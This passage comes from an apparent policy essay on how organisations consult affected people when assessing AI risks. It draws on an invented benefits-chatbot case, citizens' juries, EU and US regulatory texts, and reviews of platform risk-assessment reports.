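She couldn't know how common her problem was. If six of the 24 interviewees had the same experience, that wouldn't mean a quarter of all claimants did, because the charities probably put forward people who had had trouble. She also couldn't tell whether the underlying model ignored part of what users wrote or the agency had instructed it to ask too little. The engineers needed the transcripts to find the cause.

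Complaints are good evidence of what goes wrong but, like interviews, poor evidence of how often it happens. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), a review by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), notes that TikTok reported over 98 per cent accuracy for its automated moderation but reinstated about 1.3 million of some 3 million items after complaints in the first half of 2025. ECNL reasonably asks for an explanation, but both figures could be right, because people complain mostly when they think the platform has made a mistake. If TikTok had made 100 million decisions and got 2 per cent wrong, it would have made two million mistakes, more than enough to account for the reinstated items.

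In a discussion of the EU's AI Act, Mantelero (2025) recommends combining expert evaluation with participation by the people whose rights are at stake. In the invented case, the interviews gave the agency a scenario worth testing, and the test then gave the claimants a number that the agency couldn't dismiss as one person's bad luck.

### When people disagree

Groups can want incompatible things. Suppose the engineers' first repair adds five questions for everyone. People with fluctuating conditions welcome it, and the share of them who give up falls from 18 to 3 per cent. But people with severe fatigue or learning disabilities find the conversation too long, and the share of users with stable conditions who give up rises from 2 to 5 per cent. Because users with stable conditions are a much larger group, the total number of people who give up each year rises from about 4,400 to 4,700.

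Looking for a design that suits both groups is better than holding a vote between them. For example, the revised version in the table asks everyone one short question about whether the condition varies, and asks the other questions only of those who answer "yes". A solution like this doesn't always exist, but organisations often start weighing one group against another before looking for such a design.

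Disagreements with experts usually combine a question of fact with a question of values. The agency's fraud specialists might warn that asking about bad days encourages people to exaggerate. The agency can test that factual claim by comparing medical evidence from a sample of claims made with and without the new questions. But it also has to decide how many false claims are worth accepting so that one disabled person doesn't lose her benefit. That is a question of values, and the specialists' knowledge of fraud gives them no special authority on it.

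If a conflict over values remains, the decision-maker should give extra weight to harms that are serious and hard to reverse, explain the choice, and publish any objections they overruled. A chair from outside the agency can also help, since claimants may hesitate to contradict the agency that pays their benefits.

### Asking the wider public

People who bear a risk shouldn't always decide alone how much of it is acceptable. For example, taxpayers pay for false claims, and claimants might understandably give that cost little weight. A citizens' jury is one way to involve both groups. A small, varied group of people hears from experts with different views, discusses the question for several days and makes recommendations.

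In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator and health researchers ran two citizens' juries, with 36 people in total, in Coventry and Manchester. The jurors compared AI systems that were more accurate but couldn't explain their decisions with less accurate ones that could. Van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 that jurors tended to prefer accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke, but considered explanations at least as important in recruitment and criminal justice.

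Thirty-six people can't represent a country, and the choices were hypothetical. But the juries show that the public can make careful distinctions between uses of AI, which would be lost under a single national limit on errors. Benefit claims are probably closer to the recruitment case than to the stroke case, because a claimant needs to know why a claim was refused to contest the decision.

Juries are probably less useful for setting an exact percentage, since few people have a firm view on whether 5 or 6 per cent is tolerable. The agency could instead ask jurors to choose between concrete options. One version of the chatbot might cause 4,400 eligible people a year to give up, while another causes 2,150 to give up but costs €2 million more in assessments of unsuccessful claims.

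### What the frameworks demand

The agency in the invented case consulted people voluntarily. Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, public bodies and some private organisations must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must contain, including the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. Systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits are high-risk, though the agency might argue that its chatbot isn't one of them because it only gives information.

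The article doesn't require the organisation to speak to any of those groups. Consultation appears only in a recital, which helps to interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, "where appropriate". ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, considers this involvement essential and asked the Commission to consult publicly on the template questionnaire that the AI Office must provide for these assessments. The template didn't exist when *Proposing PaFRIA* (2026) was written, so the paper sets out a participatory procedure to fill the gap in guidance.

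Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and developers may demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who follow the Code gather information about each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, "using methods such as" web searches, expert panels and "community consultations". These methods are examples, so a developer could use only web searches. If it consults people, their answers should influence its tests, because the design of model evaluations "will be informed by" the information it gathers.

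The developer also defines and justifies its own criteria for an acceptable risk. It must tell the AI Office how it decided to proceed, including whether outside input informed the decision. This requirement is useful, but a developer that used no outside input can comply by saying so, and the public may never see what it reported.

HUDERIA sets out the role of consultation in the most detail. Its four elements are an analysis of risks in context, engagement with stakeholders, the assessment itself and a plan to reduce the harm. Organisations engage stakeholders to gather information about the people affected and to check which harms and remedies are realistic. However, they do so only "as appropriate", and the Council of Europe describes the whole method as guidance without legal effect.

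The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess their systemic risks every year. Recital 90 adds that they should "test their assumptions with the groups most impacted". Like recital 96, it guides how regulators and courts read the binding articles but does not itself oblige platforms to consult, although ECNL writes as if it did.

In the United States, the main rules on AI for federal agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. Its 2024 memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, went further than any of the European texts. It stated that agencies "must consult affected communities" about AI that affects people's rights. If an agency concluded, while assessing their feedback, that a use would do more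 harm than good, it "should not use the AI".

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, as the law firm note *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains. Where appropriate, agencies "must provide an option for end users and the public to submit feedback" and use it to inform their decisions. The duty covers high-impact AI, which OMB presumes to include AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions on benefits. Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular system.

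M-24-10 would have required a federal agency with a system like the benefits chatbot to seek out claimants. Under M-25-21, a feedback form on the agency's website might be enough, but someone who wrongly believes she doesn't qualify for benefits has little reason to fill it in. M-25-21 also requires an independent reviewer inside the agency, whose comments must reach the person who signs to accept the risk, but it doesn't guarantee that the public's comments will reach that person.

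| Framework | Operative words | Legal status | In force in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | "shall perform an assessment" | Binding | No; applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, recital 96 | "could involve relevant stakeholders" | Advisory | Yes, but the article it explains doesn't apply yet |
| Code of Practice | "using methods such as" | Voluntary | Yes |
| HUDERIA | "as appropriate" | Advisory | Available for use |
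| DSA, recital 90 | "test their assumptions with the groups most impacted" | Advisory, though the risk assessment is binding | Yes |
| M-24-10 | "must consult affected communities" | Was binding on federal agencies | No; replaced in April 2025 |
| M-25-21 | "must provide an option [...] to submit feedback" | Binding on federal agencies | Yes |

### What organisations report about consultation

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides the best evidence on practice, because it requires platforms to publish their risk assessments. A joint statement published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) asked platforms to report whom they had consulted, when and how, and what they had changed as a result.

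ECNL then reviewed three rounds of assessments, from 2023 to 2025, for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The reports were over 100 pages each but did not show how consultation influenced the results. Facebook named areas in which it collected feedback, such as women's safety, but did not report what people said. TikTok mentioned attending RightsCon, a digital rights conference, but did not explain what it learned there. X listed a few civil society groups, but most of its consultation was with governments and law enforcement.

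Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions. The European Partnership for Democracy and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared the reports published in 2024 and 2025 and found "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms described and dealt with threats to public debate and elections, despite civil society's recommendations. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, should examine the platforms' assessments more critically and draw on research by academics and civil society.

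These groups have an interest in finding fault because they want platforms to consult organisations like themselves, but ECNL gives page numbers that anyone can check. The reviews show that outsiders can't tell whether consultation had any effect, since a platform might have changed a plan after a meeting and left it out of the report.

Research inside AI companies suggests that missing paperwork is only part of the problem. For *Going public* (2023), Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other specialists about public participation in commercial AI laboratories. The interviewees thought participation was valuable but described it as expensive, scattered across teams and unrewarded. It gave participants no power over decisions. The interviews predate most of today's products and safety frameworks, so they are better evidence of the obstacles than of current practice.

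Developers of the most advanced models mostly describe consulting specialists. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows an internal safety group to seek independent opinions from people with deep expertise in the risk concerned. Anthropic asked outside experts for feedback on its new constitution, a document on how its models should behave, which it published in January 2026. It said it would probably consult people in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions. This is broader than consulting only engineers, but a company would still need to ask benefit claimants what happens to them when their payments stop.

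In at least one published case, public input changed a released AI model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. In 2024 it reported that it had also used a principle from this exercise, on respecting disability rights, to train its Claude 3 models. The change concerned the models' behaviour, and Anthropic didn't present it as the result of a risk assessment or as a reason to delay or cancel a release.

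Published risk assessments that trace a changed decision to consultation with an affected community are hard to find, even in the public sector. Amsterdam came close with a system meant to flag welfare applications for closer investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the city consulted a council that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected, but the city still piloted the system on real applicants in 2023. It abandoned the system only after the pilot showed bias and no clear improvement over human caseworkers.
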